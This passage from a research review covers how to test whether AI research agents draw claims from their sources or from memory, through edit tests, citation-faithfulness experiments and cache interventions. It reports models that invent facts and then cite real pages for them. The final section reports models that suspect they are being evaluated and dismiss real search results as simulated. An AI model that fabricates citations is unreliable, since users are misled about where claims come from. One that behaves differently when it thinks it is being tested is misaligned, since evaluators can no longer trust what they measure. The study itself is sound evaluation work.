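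Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports to the stage where each error arose. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors began with the orchestrator, which assembles the report, and 14.8% with the researcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the orchestrator and 47.4% with the model that drafts the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, all of the errors began with the orchestrator.

These shares may overstate the orchestrator's role because the tracing starts from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone. The automatic labels also matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

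Three examples from AI-Q illustrate what can happen between stages:

- A summary of search results stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this commitment. The researcher repeated it and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator put a version of it in the report.
- The researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that do not exist in the cited manual. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement that was harder to recognise as false, and kept the citation.
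- The researcher had figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments from several documents but cited only an OECD report that did not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation.

In another case, the orchestrator may have written part of the report from memory. It described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food. Two parts of its sentence had no support in the notes and source list it had received, but some of those points appear in the cited article. The researchers suggest that the model was familiar with the subject. If so, it added points it remembered and cited a page that partly supports them. It could also have guessed them from the article's title.

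Loss between stages can make an agent seem to ignore its sources. Suppose the searcher reads the edited dam page, which gives 1979, but the researcher's notes record only that the dam "opened in the 1970s". The orchestrator never receives the edited date and fills in the original, 1974, from memory, so the final report contains the original date even though the searcher read the page correctly. If a value has a 90% chance of surviving each of three hand-offs, it reaches the final report only 73% of the time. An experimenter who keeps the intermediate notes can see where it was lost.

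Giving the writer more of the original text may help. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with extracts from the cited pages, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 tasks. An instruction not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors were between three and four points, so the evidence for the five-point gain is only moderate.

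### Limited access to commercial products

Experimenters rarely have such intermediate notes for commercial products. Zhang and colleagues could not run their experiment on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, because both retrieve pages on the companies' own servers. The researchers would have had to put false content on the public web and wait for search engines to index it, which they considered unethical. For these two products, they analysed only which pages the reports cited.

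Supplying files, as Zhu and colleagues did, avoids that problem, but the agent may assume the user endorses them. Developers may now have a better option. Google lets them choose which tools its research agent can use and connect it to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools and data. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* gives financial data providers as an example of what developers can connect. OpenAI's developer guide for its deep research models also describes connections to outside servers and file search.

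An experimenter could therefore replace Google's web search with a search tool that returns saved pages, some of them edited. The server's log would show what the agent requested and received, but not how it used the text, since developers can see only summaries of its reasoning. The agent might also give more weight to a developer's private source than to the open web. Such a test would examine the product's planning, reading and writing, but not the search system ordinary users rely on.

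Cost is a smaller obstacle. Google estimates that a typical task costs $1 to $3 with the standard agent and $3 to $7 with Max, the more thorough version. A test of 40 questions, each run ten times on the original pages and ten times on the edited pages, would take 800 runs and cost about $800 to $2,400 with the standard agent.

There appears to be no published study that edits facts in existing pages and then scores a commercial product's whole report claim by claim. Several studies do parts of this:

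- Abbas and colleagues edited facts in retrieved passages, but did not test research agents.
- *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examined how opposing rankings of the same documents affect the evidence an open-source research agent reads. It did not change the facts in the documents.
- *CITECHOICE* (2026) rewrote documents to test how their structure affects which ones an agent cites, with instructions to preserve every factual claim.
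- *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) split research reports into individual claims and checked them against the cited pages, but it did not alter the pages.

The missing study matters because checking one conclusion per report can't show how much of the report depends on its sources. Gemini's 54% is the share of reports that endorsed one planted conclusion. Those reports may contain dozens of other claims, and the experiment does not show which came from their cited pages and which came from memory.

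## Testing whether the source a model names is the one it used

A citation implies that a claim came from the cited page. A user can also ask a model whether it took a fact from a page or already knew it. If the answers were reliable, researchers could use them, instead of editing pages, to learn which claims in a long report depend on their sources. To test the answers, researchers change what the model reads, or what it has stored while reading, and see whether the source it names changes as it should.

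### Moving a statement into an unrelated document

The original test of this kind for citations comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced it. A faithful citation therefore needs both citation support and causal dependence. It should also stay the same when someone adds irrelevant documents, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this last condition in four steps:

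1. Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations, answers a question from five Wikipedia passages. It attaches each citation to a few words, such as "Emperor Penguin" in an answer about the largest penguin.
2. The researchers append those words to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether the same words appear in the new answer and whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

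A model can't learn which penguin is the largest from a passage about something else that happens to end in "Emperor Penguin". If it cites that passage, it most likely already had the answer and then looked for passages containing the same words. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

| Document that received the words | Cases | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
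| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the words appeared again in the new answer.

The 12% figure is the clearest evidence, because a random document gave the model no other reason to cite it. The other documents were already on the right topic, so a few extra words may have made them look like real support. Wallat and colleagues also write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the test supports, because ordinary documents don't usually end with a copy of the answer. The test measures how easily a citation can be drawn to the wrong document, and the share of unfaithful citations in normal use could be quite different.

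The test also doesn't show that the claim came from memory. The passage the model originally cited was still available, and Command-R+ can cite several documents for the same words. It may have read the answer in the right passage and then cited every passage that contained those words. Cohere's prompt makes this more likely because the model first writes an answer without citations and then a second version with them, so the citation comes after the claim even when the claim came from a passage.

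### The control that was missing

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

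Khan and Bhuyan pointed out that the original study reported only how often the model cited the altered document. Some of those citations might have occurred without the added words. They therefore subtracted the rate for the same set of passages without them:

Attributable rate = P(passage cited | words added) − P(passage cited | words not added)

This has the same form as the effect in an edit test. The table gives the lowest and highest results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across four sets of questions:

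| Passage that received the words | Citations counted | With the words | Without the words | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | For the same sentence | 2.9% to 14.8% | 0% | 2.9 to 14.8 points |
| Taken from a different question | For the same sentence | 2.2% to 10.8% | 0% to 0.9% | 2.1 to 10.8 points |
| Cited for another sentence | For the same sentence | 10.8% to 19.7% | 0% to 0.2% | 10.6 to 19.7 points |
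| Cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 78.9% to 89.6% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 points |

The control for the top row needs no extra runs. Deleting the added words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always picked the most probable next word, it would write its original answer again. That answer did not cite the passage for that sentence.

The bottom row shows that a rate can mislead without the control. The researchers chose these passages because the model already cited them, so the citation rate started at 100% and the added words could only lower it. Without knowing that, a reader could mistake the 79% to 90% citation rate for the altered passages as evidence of severe post-rationalization.

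The control therefore leaves the main estimate unchanged but reveals a bad way of counting. Wallat and colleagues had avoided the worst of this problem by counting only citations for the moved words. Khan and Bhuyan also object that Wallat and colleagues included only answers in which those words reappeared. In the newer experiment, the copied words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had added them to a passage, so their reappearance isn't evidence that the edit had any effect. Counting all cases would lower the 12% for random documents to 8.6% (116 of 1,344), and the 57% to between 36% and 40%. The restricted rate is still useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how often the citation moves when the claim stays the same.

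Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, which had rates of 14.0% and 14.8%, but the third had 9.1%. Across all three, citations were unfaithful in 145 of 1,123 sentences, or 13%, which is closer to one in eight. On questions about other web text, the rate was 2.9%. Like the 57%, these rates measure how often citations moved after someone copied part of the answer into another passage.

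Some of the moved citations may be faithful. The model had instructions to use only the numbered passages, and after the edit, the altered passage did contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited it simply to follow those instructions, and they did not check the cases by hand to see how often this happened. The problem is greatest for short sentences. Their software copied the four consecutive words with the most letters, so from "The dam opened in 1974" it would take "dam opened in 1974", and a passage that ends with those words does support the claim.

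Evidence from inside a model makes word matching a plausible explanation for at least some of the results. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones made the model start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. However, they did not trace how it produced the answer, and they found these influences in one small model reading one short document at a time.

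### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards those that match a reference. All four models share the same starting point, so the comparison shows whether the additional training changed how they cite. The table gives the attributable rate for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited:

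| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the base model on any dataset. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse, with a higher rate than the base model. These results are to be expected, since the rewards did not penalize an agent that found the right answer but cited a passage it had not used.

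The results rule out a large improvement from the training but not a moderate one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, which is about half the 14% base rate. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the training could have halved the rate there without the researchers noticing.

They are also weak evidence of how the agents cite during a search. Khan and Bhuyan switched searching off and gave every model the same five passages, because different searches would have made the citations impossible to compare. This was an unfamiliar task for the agents. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again.

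Khan and Bhuyan propose using the moved-statement test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the copied words. A model could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring stray phrases at the end of passages, where the researchers always put the copied words. Checking the result of this training would therefore require a different test.

### Changing the document before asking for the source

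Asking a model where it got an answer might work better than reading its citations, because the model does not have to find a passage that fits. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models answer that question. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then stated whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Its instructions were to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. These are the typical results for the capital of France:

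| Document | Answer | Source the model names |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

The model could produce these reports by rereading the document to check whether it contains the answer, by checking whether the answer agrees with what it learned in training, or by relying on some trace of how it produced the answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache.

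A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. They depend on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the word "Paris" in an answer leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Researchers can edit the cache to change what the model has stored about a text without changing the text of the question or answer.

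Afendulev and colleagues first changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked for its source. If the model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", they removed the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada, leaving the stored question and answer alone. In the reverse test, the model answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, and the researchers then inserted the sentence stating that the capital is Paris. All four models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, still named the document in every case of the first test and their own knowledge in every case of the second. The models could quote the replacement document when asked, so they had access to it. They evidently did not decide which source to name by checking the answer against the current document.

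Next, the researchers transplanted the stored question and answer between two runs. Both runs had the same question and answer, "Paris", but in one the model had read the relevant sentence about France, and in the other it had read an irrelevant or neutral sentence. After the transplant, the source the model named matched the run that the stored question and answer came from in 100% of cases. A model with the sentence about France still in its cache named its own knowledge, and one with only the sentence about snow named the document. Transplants between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, the source named matched the run the transplant came from in 97.2% to 100% of cases.

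Since the answer was the same in both runs, the model can't have chosen which source to name just by comparing its answer with its background knowledge. The results are strong evidence that, in this task, the model's report of its source depends on information stored while it processed the question and answered.

### What the stored trace records

Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored trace records that the document contained an answer, that the model used it, or both. In a further experiment, they took the average difference between the values stored after supporting documents and after irrelevant ones, and added it to or subtracted it from the cache while two of the models were answering. This switched 51% to 85% of answers between the document's value and the remembered one, against the model's instructions. The trace therefore has some connection with choosing a source,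 but the experiment can't isolate use because the two kinds of document also differed in whether they contained the answer.

The 0% and 100% figures do not measure how accurate the reports are, because the researchers kept only runs in which the unedited model gave the expected answer and named the expected source. These made up 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions, and 81% to 82% for one model with irrelevant facts. This selection makes it clear that a later change came from the edit, but it removes the unexpected reports that a study of accuracy would have to count. The task was also very simple, with one short document and one wording of the question about sources.

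When the document and the model's memory agree, it is unclear which source an accurate report would name. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) proposes that a model should credit outside information if and only if it would have given a different answer without it. Every model in the cache experiment could name the capital of France without help, so by this standard the right source for "Paris" is the model's own knowledge, even when the document also says Paris. But the same models answered "Tokyo" when the document said Tokyo, so an edit test would show that the answer depends on the document. Anyone who asks a model for its source has to specify whether they want to know if the model needed the document or if it followed the document.

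### Whether asking can replace an edit test

No study has yet shown that a research agent's statements about its sources agree with the results of edit tests. Citations are a poor guide to which source a model used, since the larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested gave citations about as often when they kept the original value as when they followed the edited passage.

Long runs make direct questions less reliable too. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models pairs of words in which the second word was either supplied or generated by the model. The models recognised all of their own words when asked immediately. When asked only after a whole series of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. They attributed most of their own words to an outside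 source. Recognising one's own word is a different task from recognising a remembered fact, and these models are older and smaller than those in commercial agents. Still, an agent that made the same mistake would credit its sources with things it had generated itself.

Many research agents also split the work between a searcher and a writer, which would destroy the trace Afendulev and colleagues found. The searcher usually passes its findings on as text, so the writer starts with a new cache that contains only what it stored while reading those notes. If the notes give 1974 as the year the dam opened, the writer may correctly report that it took the year from the notes, but it has no record of whether the searcher read the year on a page or remembered it.

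A model's internal signals could eventually be a better guide to which source it used than its own statements. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory, even on kinds of data the classifier had not seen in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested other methods on the case that matters most for citations, where a page repeats information the model has memorized, and found that all of them performed near chance at telling the two sources apart. Abbas and colleagues had more success by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.65 on claims the model could produce from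 memory. Such methods also need access to internal states or word probabilities, which commercial research products generally do not provide.

*Did the Model Use That?* reports that counterfactual training makes models better at identifying the information that affected their answers. Researchers would still need interventions to test whether this improvement carries over to a particular agent. They could edit a sample of the facts in its sources, ask the agent where each claim came from, and compare its answers with the effects of the edits. If the two agreed closely, researchers could extend the results by asking the agent about claims that are hard to test with edits, such as a general conclusion drawn from several pages.

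## How to build a valid test of a research agent

The experiments described so far can produce similar percentages for very different reasons. The table compares eight of these experiments. "Rival memory" means the model could have given the original value without any documents.

| Experiment | Change | True evidence left? | Rival memory? | Output | Adoption can mean | Retention can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
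| Abbas and colleagues | A value in every supplied passage | No, after they corrected the titles | Measured for one model | Cited answer | The model followed the passages | Memory or disbelief |
| Yang and colleagues | Every relevant search result | No | Yes, for about half the questions | Short answer | The agent followed its search results | Memory or disbelief |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Every page, with all pages false | No | Often on HotpotQA, rarely on BrowseComp-Plus | Short answer | Not measurable without a fixed false value | Memory or disbelief |
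| Mind-ParaWorld | All the facts, which are invented | Yes, within the invented world | No | Short answer | The agent found and combined the facts | Not possible |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | One paragraph deleted | Yes, in other paragraphs | Not measured | Short answer | Not applicable | Memory, another paragraph, or no need for this one |
| *DRNoise* | One false document added | Yes, all of it | No | Short answer | The agent missed the true records or did not use them | The agent used the true records |
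| *Is Deep Research Reliable?* | False documents added | Yes, on the real web | Not measured | Long report | The agent accepted a source without checking it | The agent missed, dropped or rejected the documents |
| Wallat and colleagues | Words from the answer copied into another document | Yes | Not measured | Cited answer | The citation followed the copied words | The citation did not follow them |

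A test of how much a long report depends on its sources needs edited facts in those sources, a measurement of what the model can answer without them, and a score for every affected claim. None of the eight experiments has all three.

The protocol below uses an invented example. A user asks a research agent for a market report on industrial pumps, and the report says that a manufacturer called Tarnbeck was founded in 1987. The experimenter saves every page that the agent retrieves over several runs. The experimenter then runs the agent again with access only to the saved pages, using the originals in some runs and edited versions in others.

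### Choosing the facts

The test should include facts that the model can state without search and facts that it can't, so the first step is a closed-book baseline. The instructions should be the same with and without search. Yang and colleagues changed only the line that describes the tool.

The rule that counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly at least two times out of three will misclassify some facts. A model that gives the right year 30% of the time will pass 22% of the time, and one that gives the right year 80% of the time will fail 10% of the time. Closed-book questions involve no searching, so an experimenter can easily ask each one ten times and record the share of correct answers.

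Experimenters can use facts that the model doesn't know to measure how often the agent keeps the original value for reasons other than memory. Suppose it keeps the original value for 25% of known facts and 6% of unknown ones. Since the model doesn't know the unknown facts, the 6% must come from lucky guesses or from copies of the original value that the experimenter missed. If these are equally common for known facts, memory contributes to the other 19 percentage points.

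Old but obscure facts are better for the unknown group than recent ones. A model may be unable to give the founding year of a small pump maker from memory, but there is no particular reason for it to reject a page that does. Recent events are riskier because models sometimes treat true reports of them as fiction.

### Choosing the new value

The new value should be the same type as the original and close enough to be believable. For Tarnbeck, 1982 is a good choice. An earlier year causes fewer contradictions than a later one. If the company opened its first factory in 1989, it could have started in 1982 but not in 1992.

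The new value must also be false on every reasonable reading of the question. If Tarnbeck began trading in 1982 and became a registered company in 1987, a report that gives 1982 may be right. *DRNoise* similarly treats two documents as conflicting only if they concern the same thing, period and conditions. The experimenter should also drop any fact if the model gives the new value in the closed-book baseline or an original page already contains that value.

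Using two sizes of edit helps to distinguish reliance on memory from reasonable disbelief. Suppose an agent still writes the original year, 1987, in 12% of cases when the page is changed to say 1982, and in 30% when it is changed to say 1927. If the agent ignores the page equally often in both conditions, ignoring it can explain at most 12% of cases. At least 18 of the 30 percentage points must then be a reaction to the less believable year. With only the larger edit, there would be no way to separate the two causes.

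### Changing every copy

A founding year leaves traces in many places, and some of them don't contain the year itself:

| Place | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Company website | Since 1987 | Since 1982 |
| Search excerpt | A firm from the late 1980s | A firm from the early 1980s |
| News article from 2012 | 25th anniversary | 30th anniversary |
| Share prospectus from 2004 | 17 years in business | 22 years in business |
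| Trade directory from 2026 | 39 years in business | 44 years in business |
| Web address | /tarnbeck-history-1987 | /tarnbeck-history-1982 |

An automatic check for leftover forms of the true answer, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would find "1987" in a web address but would miss "39 years in business". An agent that read the directory could subtract 39 from 2026 and write 1987, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the answer to memory. A second model can look for such clues if it is given the edited pages and asked to work out the founding year in every way possible.

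Comparisons with other companies can also change. If a competitor was founded in 1984, the edit makes Tarnbeck the older of the two. A claim that Tarnbeck is the oldest pump maker in its region is harder to recheck, because the experimenter needs the founding year of every local competitor. For questions of this kind, *DRNoise* required a defined list of candidates and sufficiently complete records. In a market report, it may be easier to edit a fact that no ranking depends on.

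Search engines can reveal the original value too. If the index still contains the old text, a search for "Tarnbeck 1987" will put the edited page near the top because the page used to contain that year. Rebuilding the index after the edit solves this, but it can change which pages the agent finds. The experimenter can keep the original order of results to study only how the agent reads, or rebuild the index to include the edit's effect on search.

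To measure the effect of a single page, the experimenter edits only that page. The experimenter should keep these results separate from those of a test with every page edited, because false pages are harder to spot when they agree with each other. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several false pages supported one another.

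### Recording what reached the model

An agent can't adopt a value it never received, so the log should show whether the page appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the text passed to the model included the sentence with the founding year. In *DRNoise*, each search returned five excerpts of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) each. If the founding year is outside the excerpts, an agent could retrieve the page repeatedly without seeing the year.

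With a team of agents, the experimenter should also save the notes that pass between them, since an edited value can be lost before it reaches the model that writes the report. The experimenter should then report the adoption rate twice, once for all runs and once for only the runs in which the edited sentence reached that model.

The edited page should stay the same throughout a run, because a page that says 1982 on the first visit and 1987 on the second would reveal the edit. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a different design, in which a false website appeared only in the results of the agent's first search so that the agent had a chance to disregard it later. That design suits a test of whether an agent recovers from one bad result.

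If the log includes the model's reasoning, it can also show whether the model doubted the page. Rousseau and colleagues looked for such doubts in 15,400 randomly chosen reasoning steps. Two of the small search agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, almost never expressed doubt. Another, SpiqaDR, called documents irrelevant in nearly 80% of steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all steps on HotpotQA when every document was irrelevant, but it rarely questioned whether documents were true. Because the steps were chosen at random, the figures don't show how an agent reacted to a particular page. An edit test can examine the steps right after the agent reads the edited sentence.

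### Scoring the report

A market report can use both the edited and original values of the same fact. For example, if an edit changes Tarnbeck's founding year to 1982, the company profile might give 1982 while a table lists 39 years of experience, which matches the original year. A single label for the whole report would hide this disagreement, so the scorer should list every claim that depends on the founding year, label each one as adopted, retained, omitted or unclear, and record any warning separately.

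The experimenter should write down the expected answer for each claim before running the agent, because the edited value may never appear in the report. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three clinics opened in 2018 and two more in December 2019. The edit moves the later openings to January 2020, so the number open by the end of 2019 falls from five to three. A scorer that looked only for "January 2020" would miss a correct answer of "three".

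Longer outputs are harder to score. When Yang and colleagues asked three people to label 200 short answers, at least two of them agreed on every one. For 29 of 155 document summaries, all three chose different labels. Even when most of the annotators agreed on a summary, the automatic scorer was less accurate than it was on short answers, missing 5 of the 30 adoptions that people had found. The researchers' precautions for the summaries included not telling the scorer which version the agent had received and varying whether the true or the false claim came first. A test of full reports needs the same precautions and a larger sample of human labels than a test of short answers.

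### Edits that should change nothing

Rewriting a page can affect a report even if the facts stay the same. The rewritten page may be shorter, clearer or easier to quote. To measure this, some runs should use pages with harmless edits:

- A paraphrase replaces "Tarnbeck dates from 1987" with "Tarnbeck started in 1987".
- An irrelevant insertion adds a sentence about the colour of the head office.

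If a language model makes the edits, the same model should produce the harmless versions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this kind for models that interpret images. The researchers told the image editor to keep a picture's content unchanged, then looked for differences between its version and the original. For text, the equivalent is to have the model rewrite the page without changing any facts.

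Suppose the founding year disappears from 12% of reports after a paraphrase and from 20% after the year is changed to 1982. The false year then accounts for only about 8 percentage points of the omissions. Without the paraphrase as a control, all 20% might look like a reaction to the false year.

### Edits that should change the answer

Meng and colleagues made harmless edits and four kinds of edits that change what the evidence supports. They trained agents from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions by searching a supplied set of passages. The table compares their training method with a more standard one. Each row covers 300 pairs of original and edited passages.

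| Edit | Example | Correct response | New method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same fact in other words | Same answer | 92.21% | 85.58% |
| Irrelevant insertion | An unrelated fact added | Same answer | 93.83% | 91.04% |
| Deletion | A founder's birthplace removed | Another supported answer, or none | 74.83% | 63.46% |
| Value | A date moved by a month | New answer | 71.00% | 60.96% |
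| Relation | "Founded" becomes "funded" | New answer | 69.38% | 58.83% |
| Scope | "None passed" becomes "not all passed" | New answer | 62.25% | 50.58% |

With the new method, success averaged 69.36% across the four edits that changed the meaning. An agent that always repeated its original answer would do well in the first two rows, where the edits kept the meaning, and badly in the other four. An agent that changed its answer whenever a page looked different would do the opposite. A test therefore needs both edits that change the meaning and edits that don't.

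Some of the failures on paraphrases have causes other than the rewording. Success required the same supported answer before and after the edit, so an agent that was wrong both times also failed. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter can compare only the questions that the agent answers correctly on the original page, and rerun that page to see how often the answer changes by chance.

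An agent can respond to a scope edit and still fail the test because it draws a wrong conclusion from the new wording. In one example, the original passage says that none of six sensors passed calibration, and the edited one says that not all of them passed. The agent trained with the new method then answered that some sensors had passed. This doesn't follow, because it is still possible that none did. A test of reading should therefore score whether the answer changed separately from whether it is correct.

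Every run in an edit test should start with an empty history, so that the agent can't draw on the original version of a document. In the deletion example, one passage says that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum, and another says that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers remove the second passage, a comparison agent still gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. The names appear to be invented, so a model that saw only the edited version could not have got the town from its training data or from the passages. If the example shows a real output, the agent must have kept the town from the original version.

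For Tarnbeck, a value edit changes the founding year from 1987 to 1982. A relation edit could say that Tarnbeck bought its main rival in 1987, which leaves the year on the page but removes the evidence for the founding date. An agent that still writes "founded in 1987" and cites this page may have remembered the date, or it may have matched the company to the nearest year without reading the verb. Making the same relation edit for companies the model doesn't know can help separate these explanations, because only careless reading can then produce the original answer.

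### How many edits are enough

With enough independent edits, the uncertainty in an adoption rate *p* is approximately:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an adoption rate of 55% and *n* = 400 independent edits, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about ±5 points, so the true rate would plausibly lie between 50% and 60%.

Edits in the same report are not independent. If an agent searches badly in one run, it may miss several edited pages at once, and if it notices one false fact, it may distrust the others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes within a report are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With *m* edits per report, the effective number of edits is:

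Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 400 edits come from 40 reports with ten edits each, and the correlation is 0.2. The effective number of edits is 400 / 2.8, or about 143, and the margin grows to about ±8 points. Adding more edits to the same reports helps little. With 20 per report, the margin is still about ±7.5 points, and with 40 reports it can't fall below about ±7 points however many edits each contains. Spreading the original 400 edits over 200 reports, two in each, would give about ±5.3 points.

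The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which the experimenter should replace with an estimate from a pilot study. Spreading the edits over more reports also makes the agent less likely to become suspicious.

Repeated runs cause a similar problem. A team might test 40 facts ten times each and report 400 results. If the outcomes for the same fact have a correlation of 0.6, the 400 results provide only as much information as about 63 independent ones, and the margin of error is about ±12 points. Repeated runs show how reliably the agent adopts a particular edit, but they provide little information about how it would treat other facts. Meng and colleagues had 2,400 results for each kind of edit, from eight separately trained copies of the agent. In their calculations, they treated these as 300 pairs of passages and also grouped questions that shared a source.

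Yang and colleagues found a 40.1% adoption rate with document summaries, based on about 22,700 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error would be less than one point. But they concerned only 45 documents, so the published 95% interval is much wider, from 31.9% to 48.5%.

Variation between runs can understate the uncertainty in a result because it doesn't include variation between sets of tasks. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three runs on the same 100 tasks. For a new set of 100 tasks, the margin of error could be as wide as ±9 points.

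Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. If adoption is around 55% for both known and unknown facts, and the test has 200 independent edits of each kind, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about ±10 points. A team that wants to detect a difference of five points needs several times as many edits.

### Agents that think the pages are fake

A model that suspects a test may treat retrieved pages differently than it would in ordinary use. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk) documents Google's Gemini dismissing real search results in this way. When a user asked about the US vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, Gemini's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and stated that it appeared to be undergoing a test. When the user asked which language models were the most advanced,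 its reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional future models.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives a similar example. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini 3 treated that date as being in the future and a draft text as fiction. Stating the date in the instructions is therefore not always enough.

The best-known case is weaker evidence about research agents because the model initially rejected material from a user, not pages it had found itself. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and search results to prove the date, and it accused him of uploading fakes. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it got one.

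None of these cases involved an edited page, but they show that a model can reject a true page because it describes events after the model's training. An experimenter who had changed a fact on that page would have counted the rejection as disbelief of the edit. Gemini 3 is a year old, but newer models still think about whether their surroundings are real. In the simulated cybersecurity tasks of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models wondered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

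Small details can reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat in which agents noticed placeholder names and equipment readings of zero. After the researchers fixed these and other clues, words such as "simulation" appeared in only 3 of 672 sets of reports. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the agents believed the habitat was real. In a closed copy of the web, similar clues might include pages that all load instantly, broken links, or several websites with the same writing style.

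*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute asks models to tell test data from real use. An experimenter could adapt this by showing a model logs from runs with original and edited pages and asking which pages someone had altered. If the model does no better than chance, the edits are probably hard to notice. If it does better, the agent may still not have noticed them during its research, because nobody had told it to look.

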